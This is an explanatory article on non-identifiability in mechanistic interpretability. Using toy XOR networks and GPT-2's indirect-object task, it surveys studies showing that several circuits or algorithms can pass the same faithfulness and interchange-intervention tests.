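# Non-identifiability of mechanistic explanations: when several circuits or algorithms fit one neural network

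## What would it mean for a network to have one correct explanation?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network by identifying which of its parts produce a given behaviour and what procedure those parts carry out. A complete explanation therefore includes an algorithm that a person can follow (the *what*) and the place in the network that runs it (the *where*). In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found that the field's own tests do not guarantee a single explanation for one behaviour of one network. Even a toy network with two hidden layers of three neurons each had tens of thousands of explanations that passed. This problem is called non-identifiability, a term from statistics.

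Much of the field had assumed that a network has one correct explanation. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, call this the functional anisotropy hypothesis: each ability of a language model sits in one mechanism, or nearly one. They find it built into the benchmarks, which reward a method for recovering a mechanism that the designers planted, or for returning the smallest set of parts that still does the job. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, find the same assumption in papers that refer to *the* circuit for a task. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten hand-picked papers and found none with a section on the assumptions under which its evidence would single out one causal explanation. A larger audit of thirty papers by two human coders found no such section either. They write that "validation is not identification":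 a proposed explanation can pass a test that a rival would also have passed.

### The network as a causal model

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and passes them through many small components. Each component reads some numbers and computes new ones, called its activations. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, the main components are attention heads, which move information between word positions, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which process the information at each position. Every component reads from a shared running total and adds its output to it. We can draw the network as a graph, with a node for each component and an edge wherever one component reads another's output.

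This graph is also a causal model in the strict sense. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of the others. In a network, the activations are the variables and the weights determine the rules. An intervention replaces one rule with a constant, which means the researcher sets an activation to some value and lets the rest of the computation run as usual. Unlike with an economy or the weather, anyone with the weights can measure and set every variable exactly, so the low-level causal facts are all available already. Researchers still need a simpler description that a person can understand, and several such descriptions may fit the same facts.

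### The standard test task

Most of the argument about language models runs through one small task, indirect object identification. The model should complete "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it in a study of GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, and Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, count it among the most studied tasks in the field. Its attraction is that a short procedure solves it:

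1. Find all the names in the sentence so far.
2. Strike out any name that occurs twice.
3. Output the name that remains.

A procedure of this sort is a *high-level algorithm*: a short, readable proposal for what the network computes.

A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to the researcher, produces the behaviour. For this task, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes, three of which correspond to the three steps. Duplicate token heads signal that "John" has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass that signal on and turn later heads' attention away from "John". Name mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The circuit also contains a few heads that make the right answer less likely.

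To check such a proposal, researchers switch off everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour persists. Switching off a component is called *ablation*. The crudest method sets the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the output's usual average. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced each output with its mean over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice. A third method substitutes the component's output on a single other input.

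*Faithfulness* measures how closely the circuit's output then matches the full network's. The usual metric here is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". Across 100,000 sentences, the full model's logit difference averaged 3.56, and it scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time. The circuit's average was 0.46 lower, or 87% of the full model's.

That figure depends on choices about measurement. Mueller and colleagues point out that papers often define faithfulness ad hoc, and that the word covers two aims: finding the parts that help the model succeed, and finding every part with an effect, including heads that push the wrong way. Their own formula is

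faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(network) − *m*(nothing)),

where *m* is a logit difference and "nothing" is the network with all components ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the behaviour, and 1 means that it matches the full network. Chen and colleagues work with a stricter object, a *standalone circuit* (they call it a sheaf), which must still perform the task with zeros everywhere outside it. Under the other forms of ablation the discarded parts still supply averages or borrowed activations, and a circuit may lean on those.

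### Testing an algorithm as well as a location

Faithfulness concerns where in the network a behaviour is computed. A circuit can reproduce the behaviour even if the researcher is wrong about what its parts compute, so testing that interpretation takes another kind of experiment. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. The hypothesis is that the network first computes *x* + *y*, stores the result at some location L, and then adds *z*.

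The hypothesis needs a *mapping*, a rule for which activations count as which value of a variable in the algorithm. Here it pairs the activations at L with the values of *x* + *y*. The test is an *interchange intervention*. We run the network on (4, 5, 6) and save the activations at L. Then we run it on (1, 2, 3), replacing the activations at L with the saved ones. If L holds the sum of the first two numbers, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

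An output of 12 would support the hypothesis, but it would also fit the hypothesis that L holds *y* + *z*, because the same swap would then give 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12. Taking the saved activations from (4, 5, 9) separates the two, since the original hypothesis still predicts 12 and the alternative predicts 15. Researchers therefore run many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps whose output matches the algorithm's prediction. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if this accuracy is 100%, and an approximate one if it is lower. The method is very general, because any algorithm can be written as a causal model. However, it scores one hypothesis at a time, and a perfect score for one does not rule out a perfect score for another.

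### Identifiability, in statistics and for explanations

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting θ of its unknown parameters. The model is *identifiable* if different settings always produce different distributions of the data, that is, if θ ≠ θ′ implies P(θ) ≠ P(θ′). If two parcels weigh 5 kg together, they might weigh 2 and 3 kg or 1 and 4 kg, and more readings of their combined weight would not show which. Weighing one parcel alone would determine both weights.

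Méloux and colleagues applied the idea to explanations. A method of explaining networks is identifiable if two *incompatible* explanations can never both meet its standards. They call two explanations incompatible when they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but involve different algorithms or the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

Many differences between explanations fall outside this definition. The three-step procedure for finding "Mary" and the list of 26 heads can both be right, because they describe one behaviour at two levels of detail. An account of how GPT-2 small picks the name is also compatible with an account of how it places commas, because they explain different behaviours. But a proposal that the model counts how often each name occurs and outputs the rarest would conflict with the explanation that it strikes out the repeated name.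 Both give the same answer on the standard sentences and are equally detailed, but they describe different steps.

A 2025 position paper turned this into a general definition. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. It describes every interpretability task by three choices:

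- the questions, with a weight for each (written μ), such as "what is the output if this activation is set to zero?";
- the explanations allowed (ℰ), such as all circuits made of attention heads;
- the measure of error (*D*) between the network's true answer to a question and the answer that an explanation gives.

Each allowed explanation *e* then has an average error

L(*e*) = average over questions *q* drawn from μ of *D*(true answer to *q*, answer from *e*).

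The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest L, ignoring differences declared harmless in advance, such as a rotation of the activation coordinates. If several explanations tie, an honest researcher would report all of them, a set called the *equivalence class*.

The familiar scores are special cases. For circuit faithfulness, the allowed explanations are subgraphs, the question is what the network outputs when everything outside the subgraph is ablated, and *D* is the gap between that output and the full network's. Interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L, where the allowed explanations are mappings, the questions are swaps, and each prediction has an error of 0 or 1.

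By this definition, identifiability depends on both the network and the task, so one network may have a unique explanation under one list of questions and many under another. A tie is also different from noise. If a method returns a new circuit on every run because it has seen too few examples, more examples will help, but they won't separate two circuits with exactly the same L. A unique explanation can also be a poor one, because when even the lowest L is high, none of the allowed explanations describes the network well.

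### The smallest example

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example small enough to check by hand. The input X is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, where 0 < *p* < 1. Two internal nodes copy the input, so A = X and B = X. The output is Y = A OR B, which is 1 if either node is 1. The network therefore computes Y = X through two pathways, each sufficient alone. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

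There are four possible circuits: no nodes, {A}, {B} and {A, B}. The first test is the ordinary faithfulness test, with ablated nodes set to 0. Keeping only A means holding B at 0, so the output is A OR 0, which equals X, and {A} is perfectly faithful. By the same reasoning, so is {B}. {A, B} is also faithful because nothing has been removed, so three explanations tie at zero error. Only the empty circuit fails, because its output is always 0, which is wrong whenever X is 1.

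Preferring the smallest circuit rules out {A, B} but doesn't decide between {A} and {B}, which have one node each. A more refined measure of simplicity can't decide between them either, because swapping the labels A and B leaves the network unchanged but turns {A} into {B}. Any preference that depends only on the network's structure must therefore rate the two circuits equally, so a choice between them would be based only on their labels.

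The researcher can also add questions in which they set A or B by hand. A circuit that contains the node they set must predict the effect, while a circuit that omits it predicts no effect. The errors are as follows.

| Circuit | No intervention | A set to 0 | A set to 1 | B set to 0 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no nodes | *p* | *p* | 1 | *p* | 1 |
| {A} | 0 | *p* | 0 | 0 | 1 − *p* |
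| {B} | 0 | 0 | 1 − *p* | *p* | 0 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For example, when A is set to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever the input. The circuit {B} still predicts Y = X, so it is wrong whenever X is 0. Only {A, B} makes no errors, so the task now has a unique answer, which the preference for smaller circuits had excluded. These are simple interchange interventions, because setting A to 1 gives it the value it takes when X = 1.

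The original tie also depended on setting ablated parts to 0. If they are set to 1 instead, {A} alone gives A OR 1, which is always 1 and therefore wrong whenever X is 0. {B} fails in the same way, so {A, B} is the only perfect explanation, without any further questions or any change to the network. Adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations. It was obvious which ones to add here, but in a large network a redundant pathway may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows beforehand which interventions will expose it.

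Wang and colleagues had illustrated this difficulty in 2022 with an imagined model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and joins them with an OR. Finding either circuit is enough for faithfulness, so they proposed a further criterion, *completeness*, which requires the circuit and the network to behave alike even after researchers remove the same components from both. Their own circuit passed when they removed components at random or a whole class at a time. When they searched for the most damaging removals, the gap between the circuit and the network reached 3.09, compared with the full network's score of 3.56.

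All of this concerns a single trained network. Whether separately trained networks learn the same thing is a different question, known as universality. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work that found consistent circuits for indirect object identification across different sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. Such agreement doesn't show that any one of those networks has only one correct explanation. Two identical copies of the OR network would agree perfectly, yet {A} and {B} would still be equally faithful in each copy. Two networks could also have one explanation each, with the two explanations being different.

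## How many explanations does a very small network admit?

The OR network has two equally good circuits because its designer gave it two copies of one node. That example doesn't show how often such ties arise in trained networks, where nobody adds copies deliberately. To find out, Méloux and colleagues studied networks so small that a computer can try every candidate explanation. They trained them on Boolean functions, which take inputs of 0 or 1 and return 0 or 1. Their main case was XOR ("exclusive or"), which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Unlike the usual methods of finding circuits, an exhaustive search cannot miss a better explanation than the ones it returns.

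### A network with three hidden neurons

The counts are easier to follow after working through a smaller network by hand. This one has two inputs, x1 and x2, three hidden neurons and one output. The ReLU function keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- y = 0.5·h1 + 0.5·h3 − 2·h2

The network outputs 1 if y exceeds 0.25, and 0 otherwise. Both h1 and h3 equal the number of active inputs, which is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron h2 equals 1 only when both inputs are active, and it then cancels h1 and h3. Setting neurons to zero in every possible combination gives the following values of y.

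| Neurons kept | No input active | One active | Both active | Function computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | always 0 |
| h2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | always 0 |
| h1 alone, or h3 alone | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | OR |
| h1 and h3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | OR |
| h1 and h2 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | XOR |
| h2 and h3 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | XOR |
| all three | 0 | 1 | 0 | XOR |

Three of the eight sets of neurons compute XOR. A researcher can also keep all three neurons and cut single connections, such as those from x2 to h1 and from x1 to h3. Then h1 = x1 and h3 = x2, while h2 works as before. One active input gives y = 0.5, and two give 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 = −1, so the network still computes XOR, but with different intermediate quantities. In the uncut network, h1 is positive whenever at least one input is active, but after the cuts no hidden neuron carries that information. h1 and h3 each pass on one input, and only the output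 neuron combines them.

If a circuit can leave out individual connections as well as whole neurons, nine circuits are perfect. The neuron h2 must keep all its connections, because nothing else can lower y. Each input also needs a route to the output through h1, h3 or both, which gives three options for x1 and three for x2. Four of the nine circuits cannot lose another connection without failing. Two of these have six connections and two have seven, so "the smallest circuit" and "a circuit with nothing left to remove" are different requirements. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) constructs a Boolean network in which four such notions of minimality differ.

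Turning a circuit into an algorithm also takes a mapping. Suppose every neuron gets one threshold, and values above it count as "true". With a threshold of 0.5, h1 is true when at least one input is active, so it computes OR. With a threshold of 1.5 it is true only when both are, so it computes AND. The same choice exists for h3, while h2 can only be AND. Of the four combinations, the one that reads all three neurons as AND fails: the readings are then the same for no active input and for one, although the network's answers differ. The other three are consistent, in the sense that the answer always follows from the readings:

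- h1 and h3 are both OR, and the answer is "h1 or h3, and not h2";
- h1 is OR and h3 is AND, so h3 duplicates h2;
- h3 is OR and h1 is AND, so h1 duplicates h2.

Interchange interventions eliminate the last two. If we run the network on (0, 0) but set h3 to 1, its value when one input is active, then y = 0.5 and the answer changes to 1. If h3 represented AND, it would be false both before and after the swap, so the answer should have stayed the same.

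Swaps do not remove every tie. Consider a more roundabout procedure for XOR:

1. Let T be the number of active inputs.
2. Let U be true if any input is active.
3. Answer 1 if T is 1, and 0 if T is 2. If T is 0, answer 1 if U is true and 0 if not.

The final clause never matters on ordinary inputs, since T = 0 means U is false. It does matter during a swap. The procedure predicts every swap correctly if h1 and h2 together hold T and h3 holds U, and also if h3 and h2 together hold T and h1 holds U. One algorithm therefore fits the network in two different places, each with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Someone who already knows what each neuron does can derive both accounts, but the accuracy score is no basis for choosing between them.

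### Searching through all the candidates

Méloux and colleagues sort the field's methods into two strategies. The first, *where-then-what*, finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interprets it. The second, *what-then-where*, starts from a candidate algorithm and looks for a place in the network that behaves like it under interventions. Uniqueness can fail at two points in each strategy, which gives four questions, each requiring a separate search.

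| Question | What the search runs through | What a candidate must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Is there one circuit? | subsets of the network | zero circuit error: the same answers as the full network |
| Does a given circuit have one interpretation? | assignments of logic gates to the circuit's neurons | mapping consistency: activations and gates always agree |
| Does one algorithm fit the network? | candidate algorithms | perfect interchange intervention accuracy |
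| Does a given algorithm have one location? | mappings from the algorithm's variables to neurons | perfect interchange intervention accuracy |

The hand-worked network failed the first, second and fourth of these uniqueness tests. The trained XOR network, which has two hidden layers of three neurons, failed all four. It has 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to choose which to keep. Only 85 of the resulting circuits had zero circuit error, and each of those had about 536 consistent interpretations on average. That makes more than 45,000 pairs of a circuit and an interpretation, all of which fully meet the first strategy's criteria.

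The second strategy used a stricter test and produced fewer explanations, but still many. Several algorithms aligned perfectly with the network, and a single algorithm could align with it in different places. Even when the search kept only minimal mappings, which assign no more neurons than necessary, 159 remained.

Both strategies leave ties at both of their stages. This matters more than the size of the numbers because it shows where the failure occurs and rules out two remedies. Better rules for interpreting a circuit might have been enough if ties had arisen only at that step, and researchers might have started with algorithms instead of circuits if ties had arisen only in finding the circuit.

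### What raises and lowers the count

Wider networks have many more explanations. As Méloux and colleagues enlarged the hidden layers, one median count rose from 38 to about 910,000 and another from 8 to about 3,700. The hand-worked network suggests how this can happen. Removing h3 and doubling the output weight of h1 to compensate leaves exactly one perfect circuit. With two counting neurons, as above, the network has nine. With three, each with an output weight of one third, each input has seven sets of routes to the output, so there are 7 × 7 = 49 perfect circuits. All three networks have the same behaviour and the same idea behind it, but the wider ones have more ways to route the computation.

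Training one network on several gates at once instead lowered the counts, plausibly because neurons with several functions are harder to remove, although the fall alone does not establish that. The researchers also added noise during training and changed the loss cutoff, the level of error at which training stops. A lower cutoff means longer training, which might refine a network that had learned its task only roughly. None of the three changes eliminated non-identifiability.

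*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a later paper presented at a workshop of the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, examines more closely when equivalent circuits appear by varying the architecture and training of small networks, again on Boolean tasks. Networks with larger hidden layers again had significantly more equivalent circuits. The paper also tests two techniques that should discourage duplication. L1 regularisation penalises the total size of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero, and orthogonalisation pushes neurons' weights to point in different directions. Both should work against a spare copy such as h3, whose incoming weights are identical to those of h1, but in the trained networks they correlated only weakly with uniqueness.

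Task complexity was a much better predictor. As tasks became simpler, networks collapsed to one causal pathway, but the circuits became more redundant. So a network can have a single route from input to output and still contain many circuits that pass, presumably because each one keeps a different selection of dispensable parts around that route. This makes a large number of circuits poor evidence of a large number of mechanisms. The 49 circuits above show the same problem, since they come from adding copies of one neuron.

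### How far the set-up explains the result

Testing the hand-worked network on more than XOR's four possible inputs breaks some of the ties, but not all. On the input (0.4, 0), the full network has y = 0.4 and answers 1, while the circuit of h1 and h2 has y = 0.2 and answers 0. But the circuit of h2 and h3 agrees with the circuit of h1 and h2 on every input, because h1 and h3 are the same function. The version with crossed-out connections, in which h1 = x1 and h3 = x2, also agrees with both circuits on all non-negative inputs, even though its intermediate quantities differ. A researcher could instead require a circuit to reproduce y itself and not just the answer, but then only the full network, which simplifies nothing, would pass.

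Méloux and colleagues also ran the search on a classifier of handwritten digits, whose inputs are images instead of pairs of bits. They found 3,209 valid circuits, even though having more inputs can remove accidental agreement between circuits.

The objection is right that the number of explanations depends on what counts as an interpretation. The full hand-worked network has three interpretations if each neuron gets one threshold. Under any of the three, only three of the eight possible combinations of true and false occur on ordinary inputs. The output rule can return anything for the other five, so 2⁵ = 32 rules fit. Someone who treats each rule as a separate algorithm will count 96 explanations where someone else counts three. Under an even looser standard, which lets a neuron count as true only between two thresholds, h1 alone detects XOR because it equals 1 exactly when one input is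 active, but then the interpretation does most of the computation and the network hardly any.

The figure of 536 interpretations per circuit therefore depends partly on the rules of the search. The researchers counted the 85 circuits before interpreting anything, so those rules did not affect that count. A stricter vocabulary might still leave more than one explanation, because the hand-worked network had a tie under swaps. Méloux and colleagues propose tighter criteria as one way forward.

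A third objection is that deleting everything outside a circuit makes the remaining neurons work under conditions that never occur in the intact network. The circuit of h1 and h2 computes XOR when h3 is zero. But if h3 stays in place and keeps its value from (0, 1) while the network receives (0, 0), the output is 1, which is wrong. By this test h3 matters, and the two-neuron circuit is incomplete. Méloux and colleagues' second strategy avoids this problem because it deletes nothing, and it still yielded 159 mappings.

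*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post in an online series about small networks trained on logic gates, treated each candidate circuit as one component and the rest of the network as its environment, then swapped activations between two inputs. Several candidates had perfect scores on the tests of the component. Each could restore the original answer in a changed environment, and changing it destroyed that answer. The candidates differed on two tests of the environment, which measured whether the rest of the network could restore the answer without the circuit and whether changing the rest would disturb the answer. One set of neurons scored highest on both. However, different selections of connections among those neurons all had identical scores, so keeping the rest of the network running can identify which neurons belong to the circuit but still leave their connections undetermined.

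The digit classifier is larger than the XOR networks but still much smaller than a language model, and the trends in small networks point in opposite directions for language models. Wider networks had more explanations in these experiments, and language models are much wider. But language models also learn a vast number of tasks at once, and networks that learned several gates had fewer explanations.

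A later study, *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), enumerated candidates at both scales and tested them all with swaps. The researchers trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd. Each network had six hidden units, and all 30 were 100% accurate. For every possible set of units, they calculated the exact success rate of interchange interventions. The smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. This compares networks, not explanations of one network, but it shows that perfect behaviour reveals little about the size of the circuit responsible.

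Their second experiment, by contrast, found evidence of uniqueness. It used the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small and in five models of the same architecture that differed from each other only in their random seed. They tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential attention heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. At the last word of the first prompt, they replaced the chosen heads' outputs with those from a second prompt that repeated the other name. A swap succeeded if the model then preferred the second prompt's answer. GPT-2 small needed three heads for more than 90% of swaps to succeed. Each of the other five models needed two, and a check of all 144 heads found exactly one pair that was enough in each.

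So a network far larger than the XOR models can have a single explanation when the question is narrow enough. The question here was which smallest group of whole heads carries the model's answer at the final position, not how earlier parts of the model computed it or which connections they used. The result also depends on the threshold, since at 95% some of the five models needed three heads instead of two. Looser questions again allow many explanations. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) found that circuits for this task in GPT-2 small, obtained under thousands of defensible analysis settings, typically shared only 4% of their connections.

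Uniqueness is also harder to establish than sufficiency. One example is enough to show that some small set of heads suffices, but showing that no other set would do requires ruling out every alternative. In models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues needed between 32 and about 45,000 interventions to show that some small set sufficed. Ruling out every pair of heads in a single model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. For the larger sets in their experiments, there were up to 10²⁶ candidates.

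## Can a language model have several separate circuits for one task?

Méloux and colleagues tried every set of connections in the XOR network, but GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections between its components, too many for that approach. Researchers instead use a trained search, which returns one good circuit at a time. Chen and colleagues therefore kept searching the same model after finding one, with a penalty for reusing connections. They found many circuits that can each do the task alone and that overlap very little, but it is harder to establish whether GPT-2 small uses them all.

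### A search that avoids its earlier answers

Their search method, DiscoGP, leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a mask, which is a list of on/off switches with one for each connection. Gradient-based training cannot adjust a switch that has only two positions. Each connection *e* therefore gets an adjustable number *l*ₑ, and its switch is on with probability σ(*l*ₑ), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At each step the program draws a random setting of the switches and runs the model with zeros in place of the switched-off connections. It then changes the numbers to lower a total penalty:

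L = L(fidelity) + λ₁·L(sparsity) + λ₂·L(completeness) + λ₃·L(overlap),

where each λ sets the weight of a term. The fidelity term penalises wrong answers. The sparsity term is the average of σ(*l*ₑ) over all connections, so it favours small circuits. "Completeness" here has a different meaning from the one Wang and colleagues gave it: as *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) explains, the rest of the model should perform poorly once the circuit is gone.

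Chen and colleagues added the overlap term, which sums σ(*l*ₑ) over the connections that earlier searches selected and divides by the total number of connections. A reused connection therefore adds to both the sparsity and overlap penalties, and tends to stay in the mask only if the search finds no good substitute.

### Two circuits, then twenty

On the "Mary and John" task, the first circuit had 1,158 connections and the second 1,289. Both gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John" on every test sentence, where guessing would succeed half the time. The two circuits shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46, so the overlap is above chance but small.

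Without the penalty, the results of two searches from different random starting points overlapped by 18.5%. A researcher who ran only a few such searches could take that overlap as a sign that the method converges on one answer, with some noise.

The two circuits differ mainly in their connections. Their components overlap more, at 64%, but each circuit uses about 70% of all components, and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%.

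Seven grammar tests and a task on Python documentation gave similar results. In one grammar test, the model must continue "Margaret is describing" with "herself" rather than "himself". Across these eight tasks, the paired circuits scored between 91% and 100% and shared between 5% and 11% of their connections.

Chen and colleagues then collected 20 circuits for the "Mary and John" task. The circuits averaged 929 connections and 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 different connections, nearly a quarter of the model's total, but only 11 appeared in all 20 circuits. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, 39 of 11,470 connections appeared in all 20 circuits, although those circuits were larger and averaged only 80% accuracy.

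Chen and colleagues take the shrinking intersection as evidence against a common core. However, 20 random sets of this size would almost certainly have no connection in common, so 11 shared connections are far more than expected by chance. Those 11 connections also score over 90% by themselves.

### The three-connection circuit

The researchers tried every subset of the 11 connections and found a three-connection circuit that scores 86.7%. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to one attention head in layer 10, and then to the output.

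When Chen and colleagues barred their search from using the three connections, it no longer found circuits that scored above 80%. But the task mixes two sentence patterns. The repeated name comes second in the opening clause of one ("Mary and John … John gave") and first in the other ("John and Mary … John gave"). When they searched on each pattern separately, they found small, accurate circuits without any of the three connections. They conclude that no component is essential once the structure of the task is taken into account.

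That conclusion is too strong. Within one pattern, the correct name is always in the same position, so a circuit could succeed by outputting the first name, or the second, without detecting any repetition. The separate circuits may therefore solve an easier task.

Ablations in the full model are also hard to interpret. Removing any one of the three connections leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%, which means the model usually ranks the wrong name above the right one. If the connections were only links in one chain, removing any one of them should break it, so they presumably matter through other routes as well.

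### Other search methods and stricter scoring

Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with other methods, including an older one called ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a set threshold. Its results changed when the researchers altered the order in which it visited the heads within a layer, although that order is arbitrary. This can happen with an OR gate. In a toy model in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced ACDC, the method deleted whichever of the gate's inputs it visited first and kept the other.

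*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) introduced Edge Pruning, which also trains a mask but replaces missing connections with activations from another input instead of zeros. The table gives Chen and colleagues' results for the "Mary and John" task. The numbers of shared connections also depend on the number of runs, so they are best compared within a method.

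| Search | Average connections | Average accuracy | In every circuit | In at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP, overlap penalty | 929 | 99.6% | 11 | 7,382 |
| DiscoGP, random starts only | 987 | 99.9% | 20 | 6,560 |
| Edge Pruning, scored on the task's answer | 320 | 98.7% | 35 | 644 |
| Edge Pruning, scored on the whole vocabulary | 499 | 97.0% | 226 | 787 |
| ACDC, activations from another input | 353 | 90.8% | 174 | 608 |
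| ACDC, zeros | 2,195 | 87.5% | 302 | 6,951 |

The two Edge Pruning rows show that the circuits differ partly because the scoring is loose. The least similar pair shared 6% of their connections when a circuit only had to get the answer right, and 34% when it had to match the model's probabilities for every word. Bhaskar and colleagues, who also matched the full distribution, found overlaps of 50% to 70% across 12 random starts. Even with stricter scoring, none of these searches returned the same circuit every time.

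### A mathematical argument and its assumptions

Chen and colleagues also argue, with a proof, that we should expect large models to have several circuits for a task because there are so many possible circuits.

1. List each connection's contribution to the model's output scores on all the test sentences. Let D be the length of this list.
2. Assume that contributions add up, so that the effect of a circuit with *s* connections is the sum of *s* lists.
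3. Divide the range of possible sums into cells of width δ. If no single contribution exceeds B, there are at most K = (⌈2*s*B/δ⌉ + 1)^D cells, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits fall in the same cell and have nearly the same effect. With enough circuits per cell, two of them must also have little overlap.
5. If the model prefers its answer by a margin γ, any circuit whose scores stay within γ/2 of the model's gives the same answer.

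The number of circuits grows quickly with the size of the model, but the number of cells, K, grows just as quickly with D. The proof counts each attention head or MLP block as one removable contribution. GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156 of these, so it has fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ circuits of any given size. K is at least 2^D, so once D reaches 156, as it does with the scores of two names on 78 sentences, there are more cells than circuits and the proof no longer guarantees a match. Matches may still occur, since the sentences are very similar.

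Two circuits in the same cell agree with each other, but both could disagree with the full model. The proof rules this out by assuming that each circuit's scores stay close to the model's, which is much of what it needs to show. The assumption that contributions are additive is also doubtful when a circuit leaves out 97% of the connections. The theorem describes one way several circuits could arise, but the evidence that they do arise in GPT-2 comes from the experiments.

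### Small groups of neurons that change an answer

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested every subset of a small group of neurons instead of using trained masks. The questions took two steps. For example, answering "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" requires identifying Simba and then Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 influential MLP neurons and replaced the activations of each subset at the last word with those from the simpler question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" An answer "flipped" if the model then preferred the intermediate name, which is Simba in this example.

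Replacing all 12 neurons flipped 10 of 11 answers in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B, while replacing 12 random neurons flipped none. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subsets that flipped an answer had one to eight neurons. Two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer for 3 of the 10 questions that the full group flipped in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

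These alternatives were much more common when the model's confidence was low. Yavuz measured confidence as a margin, the right answer's score minus the intermediate answer's. Disjoint subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact split deserves little weight.

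Simple arithmetic would produce the same pattern. The neurons' effects roughly add up, and an answer flips once their sum exceeds the margin. Two separate subsets can each flip the answer only if the whole group's effect is at least about twice the margin. On the questions that all three models could answer, the median effect was 1.5 times the margin in Qwen and 1.8 times in the other two, and Qwen also had the fewest disjoint alternatives. Finding several sufficient subsets may therefore mean only that many neurons have small effects in the same direction and the threshold is low. These subsets also only redirect an answer, which is easier than performing the whole task alone.

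Yavuz's other experiment is directly relevant to circuits that researchers select by setting everything else to zero. Qwen3-0.6B chose between two options in questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin between the options by 27%, but giving them their values from other capital questions had almost no effect. The results differed because the neurons' activations barely changed from one question to the next, typically varying by 0.12 around a size of 2.53. Zeroing removed this nearly constant value, which the model relied on, whereas using values from other questions left it almost unchanged. The neurons therefore contributed to the margin, but there was no evidence that they held information about the particular city.

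A standalone circuit has to supply any such constants itself. This may be why ACDC kept about six times as many connections when it replaced activations with zeros as when it replaced them with activations from another input. A model may have many interchangeable ways to supply a constant, which would increase the number of circuits but not the number of ways to find the right name.

### A behaviour that depends on twenty connections

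Other evidence seems to favour a single mechanism. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) studied how models distinguish people from things. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should lead to a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" to one like "storm". The study ranked connections in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B by an estimate of their effect on this preference. Recovering at least 85% of the behaviour took about 2% to 13% of the connections.

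When Punzo and colleagues replaced the activations of just the 20 top-ranked connections with those from the opposite sentence, faithfulness fell below 0.06 in all four models. When they did the same to other sets of 20 from the next 180 connections in the ranking, faithfulness never fell below 0.58. They also removed the top 20 and repeated their search on the remaining connections, but no circuit they found had a faithfulness above 0.06.

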